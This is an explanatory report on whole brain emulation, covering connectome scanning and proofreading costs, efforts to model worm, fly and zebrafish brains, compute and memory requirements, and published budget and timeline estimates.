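At every speed researchers have achieved on a traceable sample, scanning a human brain would take around a million microscope-years. The figures that make a human scan look affordable are all projections. These projections deserve consideration because the fast light-sheet microscopes and the tissue preparation both exist, but researchers still have to make them work together, first on a large block and then on a whole mouse brain, before it makes sense to order thousands of microscopes. In 2024, Collins and colleagues thought an expansion-based human connectome might be feasible in about 25 to 50 years, though with great uncertainty. They considered one made with electron microscopes unlikely for a very long time.

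### Proofreading and the price of a neuron

The best-known cost estimate comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British health charity Wellcome on what it would take to map a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. The report recommended this as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. According to Schons's summary, imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion, and the work would take up to 17 years. Payne adds about $800 million for alignment and automatic tracing, so proofreading would make up roughly 86–95% of the total.

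The reason is the amount of labor. Wellcome estimated that manually proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years, or around three hours for each of its 70 million neurons. The hardest cells may take even longer. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron in the human cortex sample. In mouse cortex, a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type, takes about 40 hours, even when only the nearby part of its axon is proofread.

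Proofreading the 86 billion neurons of a human brain at 3.5 hours each would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full time for a year. PATHFINDER, a Google tracing system that reportedly raises proofreading throughput 84-fold, would reduce this to just under two million people. Mapping a human brain therefore requires almost entirely automatic proofreading, through either better software or barcodes.

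Schons thinks that is likely within the next few years, and he has lowered his estimates for the mouse accordingly. His 2026 essay first says that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could make a full mouse map possible in about five years for $100 million. Later it says that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and each further one tens of millions. The gap between these estimates is small compared with the drop from Wellcome's billions, but both rely on tools that nobody has yet used on a whole mouse brain. In December 2024, Payne also expected a mouse connectome within five years. E11 planned to increase the volume it could map about tenfold each year. Going from the pilot's 0.01 cubic millimeters to a whole mouse brain is a 50,000-fold increase, which would take almost five years at that rate.

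Schons estimates that a first human map would cost about $100 billion, a thousand times the mouse figure, and that each later map would cost tens of billions. The human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so scaling by volume could more than double his estimate for the first map. That estimate is far above the $4 billion for fast light microscopes, but the $4 billion excludes the staff, chemicals, storage and tracing that a full project also needs.

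Reconstructing a single neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, and now costs about $100 in small animals such as flies and larval zebrafish. Mouse neurons are larger and more branched, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require a total cost of about $10 per neuron for a mouse and $0.01 for a human.

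The cost per neuron of mapping small animals' brains fell about 165-fold in four decades, halving roughly every five years. It would have to fall another 10,000-fold to reach one cent per neuron, which would take about 70 years at the same pace. Recent progress has been faster, and a method that eliminated proofreading could achieve most of that drop at once. A richer sponsor could also accept a higher price. At ten cents per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 billion, which is little compared with what companies spend on AI.

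### What researchers have mapped so far

Researchers have completed connectomes only for very small animals. They have mapped about ten roundworms, and the fruit fly is the largest animal whose whole nervous system they have finished mapping. In June 2026, teams at Harvard and Princeton published a connectome of the complete central nervous system of an adult fly, including its equivalent of a spinal cord (Scientific Frontline, *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped*, 2026).

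Three months later, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a male fly's connectome in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons, all proofread. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. The work took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor (MRC LMB, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*), or about half an hour per neuron, even with AI doing the first pass.

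Several groups have imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish, but tracing and proofreading take longer than imaging. In the most ambitious project, researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one living larva and then scanned its brain. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons expected the finished connectome in 2026.

Only samples of mammalian brains have been densely reconstructed. The largest mouse sample in Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 survey is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but proofreaders had finished only about 1,700 of the neurons. The human sample, taken during an epilepsy operation, is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of a brain. Its scan data filled 1.4 petabytes. Software found about 16,000 neurons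 in it, and the first release included only 104 that people had proofread.

The main public effort to scan larger volumes is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. Current projects are working toward scanning blocks of 10 cubic millimeters, ten times the volume of the existing mouse sample. A human brain would fill 120,000 such blocks.

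## Turning a scan into a working brain

A complete map of a brain's wiring, called a connectome, is not enough to run an emulation. It gives the number of synapses from each neuron to every other. As Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), it leaves out how much current each synapse passes, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties that determine when each neuron fires. Model builders have to get those values elsewhere and put them into equations. The equations and values make up the functional model. Researchers are much less sure how to build this model for a human brain than how to scan the brain.

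### What the model has to supply

One of the simplest models in use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming signals push the neuron's voltage V up or down, and the voltage then drifts back toward its resting level:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I(t)

Here τ sets how slowly the voltage drifts back, and I(t) is the combined input from other neurons, expressed as a voltage. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V resets. Even this model needs a threshold and a τ for every neuron, plus a strength and a delay for every synapse. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the ion channels in its membrane. According to Schons, a single modeled neuron with a few synapses requires hundreds of parameters or more, and often millions in detailed models.

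All of that covers only the fastest of four kinds of change:

| Timescale | What the model must supply | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | how each neuron turns its inputs into spikes | equations well tested, most values unmeasured |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | brief strengthening or weakening of recently used synapses | standard equations exist |
| Minutes to hours | lasting changes in synaptic strength | models fit laboratory protocols, untested on natural activity |
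| Days to weeks | growth and loss of synapses | poorly understood |

Researchers have known the equations for fast signaling for decades and can check them against recordings from single cells. They still disagree about how much detail an emulation needs, and a model with more parameters per neuron requires a scan that captures more information from the tissue.

The brief changes are also fairly easy to model. A synapse that has just fired several times may run low on neurotransmitter, the chemical it releases, or may temporarily release more of it. Standard equations describe both effects.

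Lasting changes to synapses are harder to model because they depend on long chains of chemical reactions, gene activity and newly made proteins. Some models reproduce the changes seen in experiments that stimulate cells in set patterns, but nobody knows whether they would be accurate under the irregular activity of a living brain. The growth and removal of synapses involve still more mechanisms, and researchers understand these processes least.

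### Recording living brains

The direct way to find the missing values is to record a living brain and adjust the model until its neurons behave like the recorded ones. Builders also need recordings to check the finished model.

No experiment has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the closest attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons. These used calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that lights up when they are active. Most such recordings run at 1 to 30 frames a second, too slow to catch every spike, and last minutes or hours. Experimenters usually have to hold the animal's head still, so they see little of its natural behavior. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond but typically record from only hundreds to a few thousand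 neurons.

In mammals, current methods fall far short of recording the whole brain. The largest mouse recordings follow about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that a whole-brain recording would take 14 billion readings a second in a mouse and 17.2 trillion in a human. The best current method would have to improve about 700-fold for the mouse and 860,000-fold for the human. Faster cameras alone would not achieve this, because light does not penetrate to the deeper neurons. Electrodes can reach them, but every electrode damages the tissue it passes through.

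Passive recording also can't distinguish between the many different settings of a model that can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, experimenters have to interfere with the brain. With optogenetics, they make chosen neurons sensitive to light, switch them on, and watch how other neurons respond. This reveals causes rather than correlations, but nobody could do it for every neuron in a human brain.

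Builders would therefore have to infer the function of most human neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting wiring, molecular data and recordings from the same individual worms, fish and flies, and using them to learn how a neuron's structure and proteins predict its behavior. Builders could then apply what was learned to a scanned mammal brain. The plan is sensible and seems to be the only one available, but it assumes that relations learned in small animals will also hold in large ones. Researchers have barely begun to gather the matched datasets it requires.

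### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The roundworm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. OpenWorm, an open-science collaboration that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm to understand how its behavior emerges from its physiology (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, *OpenWorm*, 2014). *c302* (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018) describes software that generates models of the worm's nervous system at several levels of complexity, built because nobody had determined which level would reproduce its behavior. OpenWorm's virtual worm could crawl, but signals passed only from its neurons to its body, so it could not react to what it touched or smelled.

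BAAIWorm (2024) added that feedback. Its builders modeled 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel. They checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and assigned values to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then used an optimization program to adjust the synapses until the network's overall pattern of activity resembled calcium recordings. Connected to a simulated body with 96 muscles, the model zigzags toward a chemical attractant much as a real worm does. Removing the synapses or the neurons' branches impaired its forward movement.

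BAAIWorm's synapses keep fixed strengths, so it cannot learn, although real worms learn to associate smells with food or harm. Its match with recorded activity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the builders tuned the synapses to match that activity, and many other sets of strengths might have matched it equally well.

Critics of emulation often cite the worm C. elegans, which has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, but forty years later nobody has emulated it faithfully. The critics conclude that emulating a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, looks hopeless.

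Schons replies that researchers lacked data. They had enough computing power, since a 1980s chip could already run about 2,000 simple neurons. But the worm is hard to record because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. Researchers have measured only a few of its ion channels electrically and have had to borrow values from other species. They did not use optogenetics in worms until 2005. Even the 1986 map combined five animals of different ages and sexes, and later work found that 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age.

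This explains why the worm's case does not show that emulation is impossible. The explanation is less reassuring for humans, because the data will be far scarcer. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a group that trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict upcoming activity. The predictions stayed accurate for about 14 seconds (20 steps of 0.7 seconds). Extending them to about two minutes (180 steps) would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A laboratory could plausibly collect those, but nobody could collect the human equivalent.

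No one has shown that complete data would be enough, either. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed testing this by stimulating every neuron in the worm and measuring its effect on the others, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. If the data produced a simulated worm that behaved and learned like a real one, that would largely answer the critics, whereas a failure could no longer be blamed on a lack of data.

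### Glia and signals outside synapses

In a partial version of that experiment, researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how activity spread between 23,433 pairs of them. Signals often traveled differently from what the wiring predicted. Much of the difference came from chemicals that neurons release into their surroundings, where cells without a direct connection can pick them up. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that act over seconds to hours. Other researchers have identified 461 matching pairs of worm neuropeptides and receptors, but no simulation of the worm includes any of them.

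Researchers disagree about how much signals outside synapses matter for a human emulation. The worm relies on them unusually heavily, so studying it may lead researchers to overestimate their importance in mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues accept that such signals could prove necessary but concentrate on electrical activity, wiring and molecular labels, while Schons considers hormone-like signals essential. One reason to include them is that an animal's internal state changes its responses. A hungry fly and a full one react differently to the same drop of sugar, and a model without such signals has no obvious way to reproduce that difference.

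Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, support neurons and help regulate their chemical environment. Nobody knows how much glial activity an emulation must reproduce. A few average effects might be enough, or builders might have to model glia cell by cell.

The dispute affects the scan because researchers must choose beforehand which molecules to label. Antibodies can currently mark about four to six proteins in each round of imaging, and perhaps 20 over several rounds, while the brain uses hundreds of signaling molecules. If builders can infer the rest from each cell's type, 20 labels might be plenty. Otherwise the scan becomes slower and more expensive.

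### How much a fly's wiring can explain

The best evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information comes from flies. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of a fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They gave every neuron the same threshold, time constant and synaptic delay. If A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and s_j is +1 for an excitatory neuron and −1 for an inhibitory one, the strength of the connection was

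w_ij = k · s_j · A_ij

with a single constant k, which they set by trial and error, for the entire brain.

They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and the activity spread to neurons involved in feeding. The firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Stimulating touch neurons on the antennae revealed a pathway for grooming. The model did this with almost no information about individual cells, which few people would have expected. But Schons points out that most of the virtual brain stayed silent, so it could not interfere with the feeding response, and that the model did not fly, socialize or learn.

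Another team got further by requiring its model of the fly's visual system to perform a visual task as well as follow the connectome. They trained the network's unknown values until it could do the task. Its predictions agreed with real recordings across dozens of experiments, which is encouraging for efforts to infer function from structure. But the fly may be a favorable case. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and drives much of the fly's behavior directly, whereas learning shapes much of the function of mammalian cortex.

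### Eon's fly and the digital sphinx

Eon Systems built its virtual fly of March 2026 by connecting Shiu's brain model to a simulated body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" but did not explain how the company measured accuracy.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a more careful technical account, explains how the simulation works. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "groom". Existing controllers for walking and grooming execute these instructions. The company chose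 the links between neurons and instructions partly by hand. It describes the visual activity in its video as somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does.

The brain model therefore chooses among a few ready-made behaviors. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into leg movements. Eon's model includes none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes the related point that a body with built-in balance and gait can turn even random signals into convincing behavior.

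Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team illustrated the problem by building a "digital sphinx". They attached a model of the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked, even though worms have no legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that connecting any random network to the body the way Eon did might also produce a walking fly. Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, partly agreed and said he might prefer to call the fly a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

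The sphinx is not an exact copy of Eon's method, since Eon had published no paper or code. Peer reviewers of *The digital sphinx* also wanted a missing comparison, with the worm's wiring replaced by random or shuffled connections. One noted that the worm's circuits produce rhythms for crawling, which might help with the rhythm of walking. Still, the paper seems right that lifelike movement is poor evidence for a brain model when something else in the system has learned how to move.

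A better test would examine the model's internal activity. Flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, and a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether a digital fly shows the same dynamics. A shuffled connectome should fail this test, so passing it would be informative.

Researchers now have better maps. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the map of the fly's full nervous system, published in June 2026, shows local circuits working together to coordinate behavior. A model that omits the nerve cord therefore omits much of the control of behavior. The release of the male fly's connectome, which also includes the nerve cord, prompted hobbyists to post videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations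 whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The builder of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it had trained on a single song and could not play others.

### Forecasting activity in a fish

Larval zebrafish allow a more direct check, because researchers can record most of the brain and compare a model's output with the activity of the actual neurons. Google researchers and their partners released ZAPBench, a benchmark for this comparison, in 2025. It uses a recording from the larva whose brain they are also mapping. Modelers are given a stretch of the recording and must forecast each neuron's activity over roughly the next half-minute. The first models beat simple baselines but left plenty of room for improvement.

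Those models learned from the recordings alone. Once the fish's connectome is complete, modelers can add it and see how much the wiring improves forecasts of activity in a vertebrate brain. Even excellent forecasts would not show that a model is an emulation, since a network can predict activity without reproducing its causes. The forecasts also cover only half a minute, which is too short to test whether a model learns as the fish does.

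### The rules of learning

None of these models changes with experience the way its animal does. Their builders have tested the fast part of the functional model but mostly left out the update rules, which govern how neurons and synapses change over minutes to years. Without those rules, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not remember a conversation or learn a new skill.

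To learn the rules by which synapses change, researchers would like to watch the same synapses over hours or days in a living brain. They cannot do this at full resolution, because the scanning methods that show every synapse need dead tissue and capture only a single moment. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but conditions there may differ from those in a brain. Large-scale brain recordings average over thousands or millions of cells, and many different rules could produce the same average.

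The update rules may also have to be quite accurate. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories. Common antidepressants alter emotional responses, and lack of sleep interferes with storing what a person has learned. These chemical changes are small and leave the brain's wiring largely the same. By contrast, people who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might therefore seem coherent but behave like the original person on a drug that never wears off, with altered moods, learning and judgment.

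The comparison is loose because drugs affect fast signaling too. The outcome could be worse if small errors built up until the emulation reached a state that no living brain can enter. Either outcome would be a serious problem for a strategy that depends on copying people for their good judgment, especially if the changes appeared only after months of apparently normal behavior.

Researchers could try to measure the rules cell by cell. They would need a large table with entries of the form "a neuron of type X in state Y, receiving inputs Z, ends up in state W after time T". For each entry, they would grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a chosen chemical environment, preserve them at a chosen moment, and stain and image them to read their molecular state. At large scale, each measurement might cost $30 to $100.

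Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. If researchers had to test 1,000 types of neuron, each in 10 states with 10 patterns of input over 10 lengths of time, they would need a million. If they also had to repeat every test in 100 different mixtures of hormones and other signaling chemicals, they would need a hundred million. Including equipment, a million measurements would cost roughly $100 million, which is small compared with the cost of scanning a human brain, and a hundred million would cost roughly $5–10 billion. Needing only a million is plausible only if neurons of the same type follow the same rules, and there's little evidence yet that they do.

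Researchers could instead simulate the molecules inside synapses. Because a simulation shows the whole course of a change, they might need 10 to 100 times fewer runs. But with current algorithms, each run would cost roughly $20,000 to $2 million, even on fast graphics chips, so physical experiments are better value for now.

Builders would probably pay most of the cost only once. If people differ mainly in their wiring, the same rules could be reused for every emulation, with some adjustment for genetic differences. More money could buy more dishes and microscopes, but it could not eliminate the delays. Neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature before each new round of experiments can begin. Checking that an emulation is still sane after a year of experience would also take a year, unless the emulation ran faster than a biological brain.

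## The computing an emulation needs and what the first ones could do

If researchers solve the scanning and modeling problems before de novo AGI arrives, the first emulations would have to do useful work in the time left. N emulations running at s times human speed for L years produce N × s × L years of thought. Hardware largely determines N and s, and on current estimates both would be small.

### Counting the operations

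Nobody knows how much biological detail a human emulation needs, so estimates of the computing it requires vary widely. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the 2008 roadmap's figures ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. They use two example models instead. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments, tracks the neuron's ion channels, and lets synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. It updates everything 10,000 times a second.

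The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sets out the arithmetic. Each update takes about 8 operations for a synapse and 345 for a neuron, which gives, per second:

- synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations
- neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations

Synapses make up 98% of the total. Running one emulation in real time needs about 209,000 H100 chips, roughly twice the 100,000 in xAI's Colossus cluster. Brain simulation is sparse and irregular, so it has to use the chips' general-purpose circuits, which manage about 67 trillion operations a second per chip. The cluster's combined peak of more than 10²⁰ operations a second would easily be enough, but the chips reach that speed only on the dense matrix multiplications used in AI.

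Moving the data is even harder. A program that reads 16 bytes per synapse at every step would read about 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) a second, which would take about nine million H100s.

Most of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so nearly all of a synapse's 10,000 updates a second happen when no new signal has arrived. Between signals, the synapse's state decays along a known exponential curve, so the program can wait until a signal arrives and then calculate all the missed decay at once, in about 100 operations. At one signal a second, that reduces the load per synapse from 80,000 operations a second to about 100.

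The whole simulation needs about 44 times fewer operations, rather than 800 times fewer, because the neurons' voltages change continuously and still need regular updates. Neurons account for almost all of the remaining 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The memo's estimate of the realistic gain is 10- to 50-fold, after allowing for the overhead of sending signals between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that the benefit shrinks in densely connected networks with many spikes, and that most simulation software for graphics chips still lacks this method.

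### Why memory becomes the limit

The computer has to store each synapse's strength and connections even while the synapse is inactive. Basic synapse data for a human brain take up about 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Adding long-term learning, which Zanichelli and colleagues' models leave out, roughly doubles that. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one emulation takes about 40,000 of them.

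| Limit | H100s if every synapse updates at every step | H100s if synapses update only on a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | about 5,000 |
| Memory traffic | about 9 million | no longer the limit |
| Memory capacity | 34,000 | about 40,000 |

The last column includes long-term learning and the less precise numbers. The supercomputer El Capitan has about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so one emulation would fill roughly two-thirds of it.

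The memo's overall estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents per emulation, with 20,000 as the middle figure. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million for a year of continuous use. But the middle figure assumes the operators can delete enough of the weakest synapses to reduce the data to about two petabytes. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such pruning, and pruning would be especially risky in a personal emulation. Without it, the cost is about $80,000 an hour.

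The range also covers only one kind of model. An emulation will need more computing if it requires hundreds of compartments per neuron, or detailed glia and chemical signaling, and could need less if much simpler neurons are enough.

### Simulations at human scale

Computers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) describes one built at Fudan University in Shanghai, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, that ran on 14,012 graphics chips. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 to 119 seconds, depending on how often the neurons fired. The commonly quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is the slowest case, with neurons firing about 30 times a second.

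The network was far simpler than an emulation. The team used an MRI scan of one of the researchers to measure the volume of gray matter in each small region and roughly how strongly the regions were connected. Software then filled in individual synapses at random to match those statistics. The model's neurons averaged at most about 1,000 synapses each, though real ones can have 10,000, and it left out signal delays and learning. After tuning, its simulated blood-flow signals closely matched scans of the researcher's brain at rest. Each of those signals averages over millions of neurons, so a good match is weak evidence that the wiring is right.

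In *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), the team attributed the same platform's limits to memory size, memory access and communication rather than arithmetic. A newer simulation supports that diagnosis. In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, but sustained only 24 quadrillion operations a second, about 1% of those nodes' theoretical peak.

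They also found a way to avoid storing synapses. The software draws the connections at random, so it can regenerate the same ones from the same starting number whenever a neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. Regeneration works only when the wiring follows statistical rules and never changes. An emulation made from a scan cannot use this method, because it has to store its particular synapses and alter them as it learns.

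Feng and colleagues left out learning because biologists do not yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain. Data, rather than hardware, is still the main barrier to better models, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). Hardware matters more for what emulations could do once they exist.

### Five times human speed or a thousand

Salamon assumed that emulations would run a thousand times faster than people, so a four-year lead would allow four thousand years of safety work. The memo estimates a maximum of about five times human speed, which would allow twenty years. At the Fudan simulation's best speed, four years of running would simulate about three weeks.

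The limit of five times human speed comes from the length of a time step. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and all the chips have to finish one step before starting the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds (millionths of a second) per step. With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds for the arithmetic, which leaves nine for communication. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone. At a hundred times, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to make one hop across LineShine's network.

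This limit can be loosened. Signals take time to travel along axons, and Feng and colleagues used those delays, which averaged about 76 steps in their model, to send messages in the background while the processors kept calculating. An owner with enough money could also spread the neurons over more chips. But even if messages arrived instantly, running one emulation a thousand times faster than a person would take at least 2.3 million H100s for the neurons' arithmetic alone. That is about 6% of the 40 million H100-equivalents projected to exist worldwide at the end of 2026 in the memo, which draws on the AI 2027 forecast.

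Salamon's numbers and the memo's differ mainly because of three assumptions:

- *How plentiful hardware is.* Salamon made her example conditional on there being "a lot of hardware". That is more plausible if emulation arrives late, after decades of progress in chips, but a late arrival also makes it less likely to come before AGI.
- *How much detail the model needs.* A simplified brain model could run much faster than one that tracks ion channels in every neuron.
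- *Who the lead is over.* Salamon had in mind a lead over rival emulation projects. If AI companies are already close to AGI, there may be no four-year lead to multiply.

Running many copies would make up for some of the missing speed. One percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 would support about 20 emulations. At five times human speed, they would do the work of about 100 people, for about $7 billion a year. That would be enough to staff a respectable research institute, but it is a small workforce for making superintelligence safe. Adding copies would not speed up reasoning in which each step depends on the last. A treaty that restricted AI chips might leave even fewer for emulations.

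### Whether emulations could compete with AI

According to the Foresight Institute's report on the 2023 workshop, Jacob Cannell of Vast.ai argued there that an emulation is viable only if its total cost, including scanning and running it, is no higher than the cost of AGI.

Copying an emulation spreads the cost of creating it over more hours of thought but doesn't lower the cost of running it. If F is the one-time cost of creating the emulation, H is the total hours of thought that all its copies produce, and r is the running cost per hour of thought, then each hour costs F/H + r. With enough copies, even a $100 billion scan adds little to the price of an hour. At the memo's middle figure, r is $8,000 at five times human speed and $40,000 at human speed, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time.

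Emulations compare worse with AI. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 if future models need a hundred chips each. The memo also argues that emulations would lose to AI even if they became much cheaper, because evolution had to build the brain from slow chemical parts and much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. An emulation inherits both features, which engineers designing AI can leave out.

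Cannell's test is a good guide to whether companies would pay for emulation. It is less decisive for a government or charity that wants emulations for safety, which could accept a high price. But competitors could still use cheaper AI, so expensive emulations would need either a large lead or a pause.

Hardware is improving, and Michael Andregg told the same workshop that he expected the computing requirements for emulation to fall within five to ten years. But memory has improved much more slowly than processing power. In the roughly twenty years between the Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004, and El Capitan, processing power grew about 42,000-fold and memory only 540-fold, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. If the amount of memory a dollar buys grew at the slower rate, the price of an hour of emulated thought would take about 12 years to fall from $8,000 to $200. AI would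 also benefit from the better chips, so an emulation could match a human wage and still cost more than AI.

Compression could make a bigger difference. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), published estimates of the brain's useful computation range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, with no agreed figure. At the low end, eight H100s could do the arithmetic for about $16 an hour. But they hold only 640 gigabytes, about a three-thousandth of the two petabytes in the memo's middle case. To fit in that memory, the compressed model would have to discard nearly all of the brain's stored detail while keeping what made the person worth copying.

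Some compression methods average over groups of neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of such methods, argues that researchers still need them because simulating every spike takes so much computation. Averages may be good enough for studying how a drug affects the brain, but they leave out the individual synapses that probably hold a person's memories.

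The other main option is distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the full emulation. The smaller network could probably learn to imitate the next few seconds of someone's behavior. Teaching it how the person's beliefs change over a year might require running the full emulation for a year of its own time, which at five times human speed would take about ten weeks and cost $70 million. A large project could afford that, but putting a possibly conscious person through that year only to produce training data raises moral problems. A network trained only on behavior would also have the same weakness as the chatbot trained on a diary.

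That leaves tasks for which someone specifically wants a human. The memo lists four possible reasons. An emulation could have a particular person's expertise, human values from the start, familiar mental limits, or the public's trust. For most such tasks, though, a biological human with good AI tools would be far cheaper, so an emulation has to offer something that person cannot, such as being in many places at once or restarting from a saved state. Salamon suggested testing a person repeatedly from the same starting point and then giving copies carefully chosen roles. Twenty copies of one well-tested inspector, checking the most dangerous AI projects, might be worth $7 billion a year to a government that didn't trust any AI to do the job.

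It is less clear whether the copies would deserve that trust. The memo argues that researchers can see more of what happens inside AI models than inside a brain, and will have spent far more effort testing the models. The comparison with a brain is weaker than it sounds, because operators could also read every variable in an emulation, though they might not know what the variables meant. The memo also suggests that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person could become untrustworthy in circumstances no human has experienced.

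Cannell also discussed making a few costly uploads to help ensure that an AGI behaved well before it took over the work. Emulations used this way could be slow, few and expensive, but they would have to arrive before developers made the main decisions about how AGI should behave. Developers would also have to learn something about human values from them that they could not learn from large language models or interviews with living people.

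## Published budgets and dates for emulation programs

Published dates for a human emulation range from 2028 to the next century, and cost estimates range from about $1 billion to $500 billion. None of these figures comes from a full engineering plan, and several began in short talks or workshop exercises, so the assumptions behind them matter at least as much as the numbers.

The most quoted date comes from a statistical model in Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). Robin Hanson guesses that emulation will be available within a century, according to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. David Dalrymple (davidad) estimated the cost of his plan in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a November 2023 written dialogue with Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart. Rao recorded the figures of two working groups at the 2024 Foresight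 workshop. Where an estimate gives a number of years, the table counts from the year the estimate was made.

| Who and when | What is promised | Cost | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | Emulation of one scanned brain | $1 million–$1 billion for computers, scan not priced | Median 2064 | Serious scanning work starts by 2044 |
| Hanson, 2023 | Cheap emulations of chosen people | None given | Within a century | Emulation becomes affordable |
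| McIntyre, 2023 | Personal emulation | Under $100 million for the scan, total not given | 2028 | AI can learn how brain structure produces function |
| Dalrymple, 2023 | Personal emulation, probably unable to form memories | About $500 billion | Before 2040 | Unlimited funding, and labels for dozens of proteins |
| High-fidelity group in Rao, 2024 | Human emulation built from a connectome | $2–4 billion | 2034–2039 | New imaging methods work at full scale |
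| Low-fidelity group in Rao, 2024 | Human model fitted to recordings and behavior | $1–2 billion | 2031, or as late as 2044 | A complete scan is unnecessary |
| Schons, 2026 | Scan only | About $100 billion | None given | Today's equipment prices, automatic proofreading |
| Schons, 2026 | Generic emulation | Tens of billions | Late 2040s | Emulations of small animals succeed first |
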